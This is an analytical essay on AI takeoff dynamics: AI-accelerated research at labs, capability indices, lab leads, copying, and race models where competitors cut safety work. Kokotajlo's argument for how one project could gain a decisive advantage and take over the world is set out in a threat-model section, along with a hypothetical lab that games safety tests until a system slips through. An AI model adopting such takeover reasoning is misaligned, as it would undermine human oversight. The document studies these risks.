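Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". The threshold requires that progress be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and that AI plausibly be the cause. Anthropic has told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

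In early 2025, it was unclear whether AI helped engineers. In late 2026, Anthropic seems to have had a speed-up of about 1.5 to 2, the range of the systems between the weak one and the strong ones in the earlier five-system example. So weak self-improvers did come first, and people had more than a year to observe them. It is less certain that each system was only slightly better than the one before, because there may have been a jump at Mythos Preview.

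### Why faster parts need not make a faster whole

Anthropic's engineers now produce so much code that reviewing it has become a bottleneck. This is an example of *Amdahl's law*, the rule behind the earlier calculation about the last 5% of research tasks. If a fraction p of some work becomes s times as fast, the whole becomes 1/((1 − p) + p/s) times as fast. Suppose speeding up training code takes a tenth of researchers' time. Doing it 52 times as fast would make research as a whole 1.11 times as fast, and doing it instantly would barely improve on that.

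People's attention is another limit. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* describes an October 2026 Anthropic study that found agents spend about 80% of their session time waiting for a person to respond. Even infinitely fast agents would shorten such a session by only a fifth. People can partly get around this by running several agents at once, and by August, the agents that employees directed were working six times as many hours as the employees themselves. But supervising agents also takes time, and the share of sessions spent on setting up, directing and checking AI rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% the following spring.

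Nathan Lambert, who writes about how language models are built, expects losses like these to persist. In *Lossy self-improvement*, on the website Interconnects, he accepts that models have become central to developing their successors, but expects friction to weaken the self-improvement loop, so that progress will look more linear than exponential in retrospect.

One of his reasons is that AI is best at improving a single number, such as a model's error on a test set, whereas the best researchers make many ideas work together. A model with a lower error isn't always more useful. He estimates that more than 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in the last 1% to 3% of performance, especially in getting it without damaging the model's other abilities. He also remembers that people were excited during his doctorate about AutoML, a field that tried to automate the design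 of neural networks, but it never changed his job.

He also expects the returns from extra agents to fall quickly. A researcher gains a great deal from three or four agents, and some can use 30 or 40, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks every day. The agents can't easily think of the tasks themselves, because agents built on similar models tend to propose similar ideas. However good the agents are, a company's leaders still decide which projects get computing power. Lambert considers this a smaller source of friction, but doubts that any company would let AI experiment unsupervised with billions of dollars' worth of computing power.

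METR's assessment counts against the most pessimistic reading of this argument, since the losses have not prevented a large acceleration at Anthropic. METR also saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop further progress within a year, although it changed its mind about this several times and isn't confident. But if researchers need to work ten times as fast for progress to double, as Cotra calculated, most of the gain is lost between the researcher and the finished model.

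Lambert and Anthropic disagree mainly about how much progress depends on new ideas. Lambert thinks AI will make the industry extremely good at improving existing methods, but he doubts that it will produce the new approaches needed for new kinds of AI. Anthropic replies that such ideas arrive years apart, and that in between, researchers mostly make something bigger, see what breaks and fix it. It says Claude is good at this work. Even if Claude never learns to choose research directions well, Anthropic expects the acceleration to compound, because each person will direct far more work.

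If Anthropic is right, most of the gains from AI should come in small steps, because the work that produces them already proceeds that way. Large jumps would still come mainly from new ideas, as they have so far.

### The size of the steps between systems

Measuring jumps between systems requires a scale that covers models from different years. A single test can't provide one, because new models soon get nearly everything right on an old test, while old models get almost nothing right on a new one. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests through *item response theory*, a method from educational testing, as the reference note *Epoch AI* explains. In its basic form, the method gives each model an ability and each test a difficulty, choosing the numbers that best fit the scores. It assumes that a model's expected score rises along an S-shaped curve as its ability increases relative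 to the test's difficulty. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models link their tests.

By Epoch's figures, the best score rose from about 126 (GPT-4, March 2023) to 142 (OpenAI's o1, December 2024), 150 (GPT-5, August 2025) and 167 (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026). Between the last two, it rose by about 16 points a year, close to the 15 Epoch found for the period after April 2024.

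The two largest jumps from one record holder to the next were about 6 points each. Both came in late 2024 with the o1 models, the first that OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering. At 15 points a year, 6 points is about five months of progress. This probably understates how surprising the jumps were, because the o1 models helped establish that rate. According to Epoch, progress after April 2024 was about 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year. At that rate, each jump was about nine months of progress, and the two together were about a year and a half.

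On either count, the jumps are much smaller than the ten years AI Impacts required for a discontinuity, even before subtracting the time since the previous record. They were still large enough to matter because AI progresses so quickly. If the length of task AI can handle doubles every four months, five months of progress makes it 2.4 times as long. The jumps also had little to do with self-improvement, since they came from a new method at a time when AI contributed little to research. AI has contributed much more since then, but that has not yet produced a bigger jump on this index.

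However, an average over many tests can hide a sudden jump in one ability. Between May 2025 and April 2026, Claude's result on the training-code task rose seventeenfold, while Epoch's index kept rising at about its usual pace. Cunningham and colleagues warn that AI's ability to improve algorithms could accelerate sharply without a similar gain in most economically valuable tasks. A broad index would show little of this acceleration at first, even though progress in improving algorithms matters most for the self-improvement loop.

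The choice of tests also affects the result. Epoch's index shows a steady rise since 2024, but Anthropic's version shows the company's progress nearly doubling. Anthropic used Epoch's method but added many internal tests, so scores on the two are not directly comparable. Todd's best guess, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, is that Anthropic's version contains more programming and long tasks, while mathematics drives more of the progress at the top of Epoch's. He would pay most attention to Anthropic's, because skill at programming and long tasks matters more for a feedback loop.

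METR's *time horizon* measures such skills more directly. It is the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Anthropic gives a horizon of about four minutes for its best model of March 2024, an hour and a half for one released a year later, and 12 hours for one a year after that. The last increase is eightfold, equivalent to doubling every four months. METR could establish only that Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours, because it didn't have enough longer tasks. The measurement would therefore miss a jump well beyond that length.

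Published scores also depend on what companies choose to release. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. If it releases only the last one, the public will see one large improvement where the company's researchers saw three smaller ones.

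## Which project builds first

The argument that the first self-improving system will be weak depends on what developers choose to build, when they use it, and what they release. It assumes that several projects want an AI that can improve AI, and that the first such system will be the one that takes the least time to build.

A project can break the second assumption by skipping a system, so the assumption isn't true by definition. In the earlier example, the weak, middling and strong systems needed 24, 27 and 36 months of work. A project that builds all three finishes the weak one first, even if it has no competitors. A strong system comes first only if some project skips the weaker ones and works for the full 36 months. That project must be more than 12 months ahead of everyone else, or a competitor will finish a weak system first. It also goes without the weaker systems' help, which would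 have let it finish the strong one 3.3 months sooner.

Skipping is unlikely if several projects are similarly strong, all are trying, none is willing to wait, and none is secretly far ahead. If one of these conditions fails, progress may still be continuous by some of the three measures. These compare the frontier with its own trend, each system with the one before, and the leading project with the second.

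### A rich project in a neglected field

AlphaGo is the usual example of a project much stronger than its competitors. *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (Brundage, 2016) puts its team at 15 to 20 people, compared with one or two for Facebook's competing program. The largest version of AlphaGo ran on 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics processors. Facebook's program used 64 graphics processors, but Brundage found no other Go program that used more than about 36 ordinary processors.

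Much of AlphaGo's strength came from this hardware. With 48 ordinary processors and one graphics processor, it was only slightly better than the leading earlier programs. More hardware alone raised its Elo rating from around 2200 to well over 3000, roughly the difference between an amateur and a professional. Brundage suggested that if DeepMind had started ten or twenty years later with the same algorithms, better hardware might have taken Go programs from amateur to superhuman play in one leap. A jump can therefore be larger when a problem has been neglected, because hardware keeps improving in the meantime.

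Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky discussed the size of the jump in September 2021. Christiano estimated that Go programs had improved by about one stone (a unit of handicap) a year since 1980. The AlphaGo version that beat the European champion, Fan Hui, was four or five stones stronger than the best programs of four years earlier, so it was hardly ahead of the trend. Its successor AlphaZero was about 3,200 Elo points stronger than the best program of 2012. At 200 points a year, that gain would have taken 16 years, so AlphaZero arrived about 11 years early. Part of the gain came from extra hardware, and games between versions of the same program tend to exaggerate rating differences. Christiano's best guess was that AlphaZero was ten years ahead of the trend, up from five or six at the start of the discussion.

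Yudkowsky suspected that somebody had chosen in hindsight to measure progress at Go in stones because that made the result look predictable. He thought going from strong amateur to top professional in four years was an enormous leap. Christiano answered that a stone, as he used the term, was worth a roughly fixed number of Elo points, and that his graph of the trend dated from 2014, before AlphaGo.

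Chess programs had attracted much more effort than Go programs, and their progress was smoother. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*, the largest notable jump between 1984 and 2018 equaled four years of progress. This difference between the games is what we would expect if jumps are more likely in neglected fields, though two games are too few to establish a rule.

The three-system example shows which measures fail in such a case. Suppose the existing projects have done 20 months of work when a newcomer starts from their published results and works ten times as fast. Even without AI help, it finishes the weak system 12 days after starting and the strong one after 1.6 months. By then the other projects have done only 21.6 months of work, so the newcomer is more than 14 months ahead of both the old trend and its nearest competitor. Its systems can still improve in small steps,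 but too quickly for others to learn much from them.

### Whether AI could be neglected like Go

Barnett thought AlphaGo was probably a discontinuity, most likely caused by a jump in spending. He did not consider it good evidence about general AI, because he expected funding gaps to be much smaller for systems with economic value. Christiano argued similarly, in the discussion with Yudkowsky and Cotra, that new inventions usually start small and attract few people because they aren't yet very useful. Airplanes, for example, had to become much better than the Wright Flyer before they mattered, and aviation grew into an industry as they improved.

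One of Barnett's readers replied that general AI might arrive without a clear warning. In 2019, few groups were explicitly trying to build it, and DeepMind was by far the best funded of them. If general AI was closer than most people thought, the field might resemble Go after all. The reader found this implausible overall, because it would require a sudden rise in ability that nobody could detect until one project had already achieved it.

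This objection is weaker now that the leading companies are openly competing to automate AI research. Sarma and colleagues put the combined annual spending on AI infrastructure by companies such as Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta at more than $300 billion. AlphaGo had about 50 times as many ordinary processors as the largest of the other clusters Brundage found. A newcomer would have to spend about $4 trillion a year, roughly an eighth of the US economy, to spend 50 times the average of those four companies.

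Yudkowsky doubted that investors would foresee AI progress early enough to make it smoother. He had been reading about the troubles of Evergrande, a Chinese property company, for several weeks before share prices reacted sharply. Far more people can trade shares than can build AI, so he saw no reason to expect AI investment to be earlier or smoother. Christiano pointed out that the market had fallen only 1.5% during the few days of that reaction, after drifting down 2.5% in the previous two weeks. Yudkowsky said he had meant the larger swings around Evergrande itself. His example shows that investors can be late, but if they are all equally late, no project gains a lead. A case like AlphaGo therefore also requires one project to notice the opportunity well before the rest.

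A neglected method within a crowded field is harder to rule out. One critic imagined that a defender of Christiano might explain a large jump after the fact by saying that AI was crowded, but the winners used a technique almost nobody else was working on. If that explanation is always allowed, no evidence could refute the claim that crowded fields rarely see large jumps. The claim is testable only if its defenders say in advance how narrowly they define a field.

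### A leader that waits

A project with a long lead may choose not to build the weakest useful system. It might worry that a modest product would show competitors what works, or want to understand its systems better before letting them do research.

Suppose the leader in the three-system example is 18 months ahead of the second project. It stops releasing systems just before month 24, when it would have built the weak one, and reveals the strong one at month 36. The second project won't have a weak system until month 42. The frontier is still exactly on trend, because it has advanced by 12 months' worth of work in 12 months. AI Impacts' method, which subtracts the time since the previous record, would find no discontinuity. Continuity fails on the other two measures, because the new system is a year's work better than the last and the leader is far ahead of everyone else.

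Most companies seem unlikely to wait that long. Sarma and colleagues suggest that firms may be investing partly because it would be catastrophic to fall behind a competitor that develops transformative AI first. A firm that fears this has reason to use even a weak system as soon as it has one.

Waiting may also fail to solve a cautious leader's problem. A commenter on Barnett's post imagined a safety-conscious project with a lead of several years whose systems keep failing safety tests for reasons nobody can fix. The project might lose its lead, in which case a competitor builds the next system and the usual order returns. It might instead ignore some of the tests, or patch individual faults until a system slips through. If it gives up on the tests after a long delay, it may deploy a much stronger system than anyone has seen before.

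### A state project

In a slow takeoff, many competing organisations would shape the outcome, and few could control it alone. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* makes an exception for the US and Chinese governments and perhaps the largest corporations, such as Google. A government could also merge several companies' efforts or take over their computers.

The Manhattan Project is the obvious precedent. Christiano told Yudkowsky and Cotra that it was at the outer limit of what he found plausible for AI. By his rough figures, the United States did about 35% of the world's munitions spending, and the project took only a couple of percent of total munitions spending. A state can therefore get far ahead without outspending everyone else, as long as its rivals don't make a comparable attempt.

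Merging projects most directly widens the gap between the first project and the second. If a government merges the three best projects, the fourth becomes the new runner-up. Merging has a smaller effect on the frontier. The computing power used to train the best models has grown four- to sixfold a year, so tripling it overnight by combining three companies' computers equals seven to ten months of growth. The first system from the merged project could therefore be a large step up from the previous one. Tripling the number of researchers would change the pace of progress but wouldn't cause an immediate jump.

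A single company could produce a similar jump by suddenly concentrating its resources. Yudkowsky's hypothetical project, which gets an exciting result and immediately uses ten times as much computing power, would skip 15 to 20 months of growth. But it could do so only if it could divert that much computing power from its other work or get it from a supplier.

### Steps inside the company and a jump outside

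A developer can also build every weak system without telling anyone. If the project in the earlier five-system example released only the last one, the public would see one large jump instead of the small steps the company recorded.

Whether such a takeoff is continuous therefore depends partly on whose records one uses. Barnett defines continuity by what people would have expected from past progress, and the company's staff know about more of that progress. They could study the intermediate systems and fix some faults, but regulators and other researchers could not, and competitors might not realise how far behind they were.

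Something like this happened with AlphaGo. It beat Fan Hui in October 2015, but DeepMind didn't announce the result until January 2016. When Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, sounded confident about the next match, Brundage noted that Hassabis could see how the current version performed against October's. *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* asks how many versions developers try for each one they publish, which matters most for systems that seem to appear suddenly.

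Profit usually gives companies a reason to release useful systems, as Christiano argues, but this reason weakens when computing power is scarce. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for running AI models appears to be growing much faster than supply. A chip that serves customers can't run experiments at the same time. If a system speeds up a company's own research enough, keeping it in-house may be worth more than selling it.

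### How close the leading projects are

Public scores suggest that the leading models are close together. OpenAI's GPT-4 held the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, for about a year after March 2023. According to Epoch AI, the next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, with a median time at the top of about seven weeks.

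However, this counts models, and a model often replaces another from the same company. In the scores Epoch AI published in mid-2026, OpenAI led from August 2025 to June 2026 except for about three weeks, when Google's Gemini 3 Pro was ahead. Small revisions can change such a result. In Epoch's May edition, Gemini 3.1 Pro also led for two weeks in February and March.

The table shows each developer's best score in mid-2026, before GPT-6 Astra raised the record to 167. The last column converts the gap into time at the recent rate of 15 points a year.

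| Developer | Best model | Score | Months behind the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.3 | 0 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 161.0 | less than 1 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 155.1 | 5 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 154.6 | 5 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.7-Max | 153.2 | 6 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | 152.7 | 7 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 | 151.4 | 8 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 149.7 | 9 |
| xAI | Grok 4.3 Beta | 148.9 | 10 |

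Two projects were of similar strength, and several others were less than a year behind. In the three-system example, if either of the top two skipped the weak system, the other would build it first. If those two merged, or both decided to wait, the next project would need about five months to catch up.

Newcomers can start from open models, which anyone can download and run. In October 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by an average of three months. It reports that the lag has averaged four months, or 8 points on the index, since January 2026. It also found that Chinese models, many of which are open, have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

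The measured lag of open-weight models behind closed ones depends on the tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October 2026. Another comparison found that the lag was almost twice as long on private tests as on public ones. Interconnects criticises the standard tests for running models in a simple setup with a fixed budget, instead of in the coding tools that companies train them to use. If the tests understate what the best closed models can do with those tools, the true lag may be even longer.

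Computing power limits how many projects can compete. Capital spending by the largest cloud companies has quadrupled since GPT-4's release, according to Epoch AI, and Sarma and colleagues describe AI investment as concentrated in a small number of them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing power from these companies. This concentration keeps out small newcomers, which makes another AlphaGo less likely, but it also leaves fewer projects to build the intermediate systems. High spending doesn't guarantee the lead, since Meta was one of the biggest spenders and its best model was still about five months behind.

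### What public scores can hide

This comparison leaves out some of the systems that companies built in 2026. Epoch lists Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, from May 2026, as unreleased and gives it no score on the index. It is a specialised system, so it doesn't show that Google had a better general model. Anthropic's three unreleased models from July to October are more relevant, because METR's estimate of the company's acceleration was higher when it included unreleased models.

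Suppose two companies have public models that both score 161. One releases each model as soon as it is ready, and the other uses each model internally for six months before releasing it. If the second company's models improve by 15 points a year, it has an internal model that scores about 168 or 169. Its hidden lead is larger than the visible gap between OpenAI and Google in the table. If its progress has doubled to 30 points a year, the hidden lead is 15 points.

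Even a tie between released models is uncertain, because Epoch's range for GPT-5.5 Pro is 158 to 170 and its range for Claude Fable 5 is almost as wide. A model's score also doesn't measure how much research a company can do with it. A company with ten times as many computers can run ten times as many copies, and those copies may also use tools that outsiders have never tested.

The company that appears to be second may actually be ahead if it holds its models back for longer before release. Sarma and colleagues expect outsiders' estimates of how far AI has automated research to be far less reliable than the companies' own measurements. But the first company to publish its measurements may help its competitors or attract regulators, so each has a reason to wait for the others.

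## How competitors respond, and how a small lead can grow

A company that builds the first weak self-improver may not stay ahead for long. That depends largely on its competitors, who can copy the system, buy access to it, or spend more on their own research. They can also cut safety work, merge, obstruct the leader, or agree with it to slow down. Some of these responses narrow the gap between projects, some widen it, and several can do either, depending on which project acts.

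### Copying

Copying is usually the cheapest response. Rivals can read a company's publications, hire its staff or steal its secrets. They can also train their own model on answers from the leader's model, which AI researchers call *distillation*. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares copying to drafting in cycling, where a rider close behind another meets less wind. A company that follows closely also learns which ideas work before it uses much computing power on them. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, about half the 13 to 14 months it would be if they couldn't follow in this way.

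Reasoning models show how quickly a new method can spread. OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024. It said it had trained the model with reinforcement learning to reason at length, but hid the raw reasoning from users and published little about the method. DeepSeek released a preview of a similar model ten weeks later, on 20 November, and Alibaba and Google followed before the end of the year. On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek published its full R1 model for anyone to download, with a paper that explained the training. R1 roughly matched o1 on several math and programming tests. Anthropic released its first model with extended reasoning in February.

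These dates don't show how much each company copied. Several had probably been working on similar methods, and the news that the approach worked may have helped them as much as any technical detail. A company that copies the leader only catches up to where the leader recently was. By the time R1 appeared, OpenAI had announced results for o1's successor, o3.

So rivals took between ten weeks and about four months to reproduce an important method whose inventor had tried to keep the details secret. That is fast by the standards of most industries, but whether it is fast enough to prevent a large lead depends on how much progress the leader makes in the meantime.

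### Buying access, spending more and getting in the way

A rival that can't copy a self-improver may be able to rent it. Suppose the leader is ahead by three months of work at the pace of researchers without AI, and its new system doubles its research speed. The table shows the gap after a year under three assumptions about what the rival can buy.

| What the rival can buy | Gap in months of unaided work | Time the rival needs to cover it |
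|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15 | 15 months |
| A weaker version, with a speed-up of 1.5 | 9 | 6 months |
| The same system, with a speed-up of 2 | 3 | 1.5 months |

If the leader sells a weaker version of its system, the gap is smaller than if it sold nothing, but it still grows. If the leader sells its best system, the rival stays the same amount of work behind but does that work in half the time.

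Followers can narrow the gap by spending more. A follower that doubles its computing power gains the equivalent of about five or six months of growth at the recent rate. But the leader can also spend more to widen the gap, and it may find it easier to raise money. Kokotajlo lists investment and talent among the things a project attracts by being known as the leader.

Mergers work similarly, narrowing the gap if followers combine and widening it if the best projects do.

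Rivals can also try to hold the leader back. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, cite proposals for the United States and China to restrain each other by threatening to sabotage or destroy data centres. Such sabotage would narrow the gap, unless it started a war. Leaders can also obstruct rivals, for example by lobbying for rules that newcomers can't afford to follow. A government that stops a rival country from buying chips widens the gap, at least until smugglers or domestic manufacturers make up the shortage.

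### Hanson and Yudkowsky on who gets the improvements

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed in their 2008 debate about whether a self-improving system's discoveries would spread. Hanson expected them to spread through trade. Firms in a modern economy depend on innovations from many other firms, and each produces only a small part of what it uses. An AI project that didn't trade its innovations would have to invent nearly everything it used. Hanson therefore expected AI designs that can easily exchange parts and learned skills to beat closed ones, even if a closed design was somewhat better in other respects. He also thought much of human power lies in our shared culture, so a single machine would struggle to outdo the rest of the world.

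Yudkowsky thought a fairly small number of simple algorithms could improve on the human brain. A project could find these without gathering components from across the economy, and they would work better inside one mind than in separate machines that traded. Once an AI began to redesign itself, its discoveries would fit its own design, so rivals with different designs would have trouble using them. The AI would also have little reason to sell them.

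Christiano expects AI's contributions to AI research to look much like people's, which would let companies share them in the same way. So far the contributions have looked similar, and engineers at another company would understand most of what Claude has produced. Leading developers also use broadly similar model designs, so they can adopt methods like o1's from one another.

But little of this spread happens through trade. Companies mostly sell the use of their models and keep their methods secret, and rivals reproduce the methods without paying. Some gains may hardly spread at all. If an AI speeds up code that only one company runs, on that company's mix of chips, a competitor has to repeat the work. The record so far supports Hanson's conclusion better than his reason for it. It doesn't test Yudkowsky's main case, an AI that redesigns itself without people, because no such system exists.

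### Three months behind

A delay in copying matters more as progress speeds up. Suppose a follower takes the same path as the leader, three months later. The follower's ability today equals the leader's ability three months ago, so the ratio of the leader's ability to the follower's is the factor by which the leader has grown over those three months. If ability doubles every year, this ratio is 2^(3/12), or about 1.19. If it doubles every month, the ratio is 2³, or 8.

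The ratio stays constant in both cases because the doubling time is constant. When AI does the research and returns are high, growth can accelerate. For example, ability might rise as 1/(T − t), where t is the present date in months and T is the date at which the formula reaches infinity. The leader is then 1 + 3/(T − t) times as able as a follower three months behind.

| Months left before T | Leader's ability divided by the follower's |
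|---|---|
| 12 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 2 |
| 1 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 31 |

Real progress must leave this curve before T, because every round of improvement takes time. Still, a three-month delay that hardly matters a year before T could matter a great deal close to T, even though the follower is never more than three months behind.

None of this requires a large step between systems. If the leader's ability doubles every month and it builds a new system every week, each system is about 17% better than the last, but the leader is eight times as able as a follower three months behind. The frontier also stays on its trend, so the takeoff is continuous by two of the three measures, and no project has surged ahead in the way Barnett's definition rules out.

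How much power such a ratio gives the leader depends on what "eight times as able" means. If it means that the leader can run eight times as many AI researchers on the same computers, a follower with eight times as many computers could match the leader. But if the leader's systems can do things the follower's can't do at all, extra computers might not help.

In *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff*, Barnett gives the rifle as an example of a large difference in power arising without a discontinuity. Nations rich enough to manufacture rifles had a great military advantage over those that weren't, but as far as he can tell, no sudden improvement made the rifle extremely useful. Rifles improved slightly each decade, and shooting gradually became more accurate. The example supports his point, but several industrial nations had this advantage at once, and they kept one another in check. To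 dominate, one project would need a similar advantage over its closest competitors.

### Kokotajlo's argument for a decisive lead

Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that one project could become able to take over the world even in a soft takeoff. He put the chance of this at 30% or more, assuming that AI would resemble the Industrial Revolution but unfold 10 to 100 times faster.

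Kokotajlo's argument starts with military history. Ironclad steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete within a decade, and later ships made the ironclads obsolete in turn. He guessed that Germany in 1939 was about 400 Elo points stronger than the entire world of 1910, which corresponds to a 90% chance of winning. If a 30-year lead was enough to conquer the world in that era, and progress becomes 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of about four months to three years should be enough.

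Kokotajlo thought an AI project could plausibly keep such a lead. Leaks and spying depend on people and institutions, so they may not speed up along with research. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. A project with rich backers could also go years without selling much. Britain tried and failed to keep its early industrial technology from leaving the country, but Kokotajlo expected one company to keep secrets better than an entire economy. He also didn't think coalitions would solve the problem, since a coalition that shared its research would be a project that could win.

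The usual objection is that a single project would have to innovate faster than everyone else combined. Kokotajlo answered with a model in which a project can use every public idea as well as its own secret ones. Suppose ten projects each discover ten ideas a month, with no overlap. Nine publish their ideas, and the tenth keeps its ideas secret. After a year, the secretive project can use 1,200 ideas and each of the others can use 1,080, although the others together discovered nine times as many as it did.

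He later found a mistake in this argument and explained it in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage). He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. In the example, the secretive project is 120 ideas ahead, but the others together gain 90 a month, so they reach its present position in 40 days. If everyone starts to work ten times as fast, the others gain the same 120 ideas in four days.

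Kokotajlo compared two projects that share nothing to identical cars accelerating on the ramp to a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the gap in time stays at three seconds. If most ideas are public, they act like a strong wind pushing both cars, so the distance grows only slightly and the gap in time shrinks.

Suppose each project makes progress in proportion to the ideas it can use, and the leader starts three years ahead. Kokotajlo reckons that this lead becomes decisive if it is still three years long when progress is ten times as fast, because it is then worth 30 years of progress at the old pace. If the leader makes all its discoveries itself, its lead in ideas grows tenfold along with the pace, and the lead becomes decisive. If 90% of its new ideas come from public research, only the remaining 10% adds to its lead. Its lead in ideas then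 grows by a factor of 10^0.1, or 1.26, and is worth less than four years of progress at the old pace.

Kokotajlo concluded that leads shrink automatically as general progress speeds up, which makes a decisive advantage less likely the more widely research is spread. But he still thought that a company doing 30% of the relevant research at the start of a takeoff would probably gain a decisive advantage. In the calculation above, a 30% share would only double the lead in ideas, so the company would need something more, such as a longer head start. He also thought that a company might gain control of a government through lobbying and activism rather than war.

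The correction makes secrecy more important. If the leading companies published most of their work, a small lead would tend to shrink as AI sped everything up. If each keeps most of its work secret, a three-month lead stays close to three months, and the ratio between the leader and the follower can grow as in the tables.

### Cutting safety work to catch up

Followers can also go faster by taking fewer precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the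 *enmity* between teams. When e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities, and the best team leads the second by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ. Winning would then be worth slightly less than s − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win would be worth s(1 − e). The second team has no reason to undercut the leader as long as s is at most Δ/e, so the leader chooses Δ/e, or complete safety if its lead is large enough.

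This means that copying can make disaster more likely. With e = 0.5 and a lead of 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. If a rival's copying halves the lead, safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. Narrow gaps stop one project from dominating, but they can also make it harder for every project to be careful.

The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give the following chances of disaster when μ = 1.

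| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Fewer teams and less enmity make the race safer here. Information about capabilities makes it more dangerous, which surprised the researchers. If μ is larger, so that skill matters more than risk-taking, every kind of race becomes safer.

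The model describes one race in which the winner takes everything. This fits a sudden takeoff better than a continuous one, in which a company that loses one round can sell a slightly worse system and try again. But a continuous takeoff that multiplies small leads may give developers similar incentives, since each has reason to fear that its next loss will be permanent.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models companies that choose how much computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Each gains from arriving first but bears only part of the danger that its speed creates. In the model, three racing companies take 18 months to get from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, they take 69 months and the chance is about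 4%. If they kept racing but had to spend a quarter of their computing power on safety, the chance would still be 54%.

These results are less informative about absolute risk than they look. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from an AI Futures Project scenario, and set the strength of competition so that racing companies would spend half their computing power on research. The comparison between policies is more useful, though it also depends on the assumptions.

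In Gan's model, companies would slow to the coordinated pace if each published every discovery at once, because none could get ahead. Information was harmful in the earlier model because a company that learns only how close its rival is may take more risks. If it also gets everything its rival has discovered, extra speed no longer wins it the race. Gan warns that real publications come late and leave things out, and that they also help foreign rivals.

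Experimental evidence on racing is limited. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people choose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe choices paid more immediately but increased the chance of a setback for anyone who won or tied. In the main planned comparison, participants' choices did not differ between maximum risks of 60% and 90%. Their attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices.

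In a later exploratory analysis of 338 participants, the odds of choosing the unsafe option were about 1.8 times as high after the opponent had chosen it. Participants who were behind also tended to choose it more often, though this was statistically significant in only one of the two full analyses. The experiment models the pressure to keep up better than the shared danger, because a setback in the game hurt only the person who had taken the risk, while a company whose AI causes a catastrophe would also harm everyone else.

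Racing can reduce safety even if no company cuts its safety budget. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that faster development gives researchers less time to learn from the systems at each level of capability before the next level arrives. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would encourage secrecy and make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research.

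### Pledges, pauses and replies

A company could instead slow down, but it may hesitate to if its rivals won't. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development when it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor. This resembles the race model, in which the leader can be careful only in proportion to its lead.

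The open letter on pacing automated AI research centered on the same problem, stating that every company and country faces pressure not to slow down on its own. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the signatories disagreed about the remedy. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, preferred that companies design the tools voluntarily before the government stepped in. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

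Fudenberg and Koh examined whether two profit-seeking firms could slow down without government intervention. In their model, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible once the more advanced firm's AI gets ahead of safety research. Both firms race if the danger is low, and only holding back is stable if it is high. In between, they may do either, depending on what each expects of the other. The leader pauses once it is far enough ahead of safety research, while the firm behind keeps going until it catches up, so the leader's restraint narrows the gap. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress, because a firm that breaks the understanding can build a larger lead before its rival notices.

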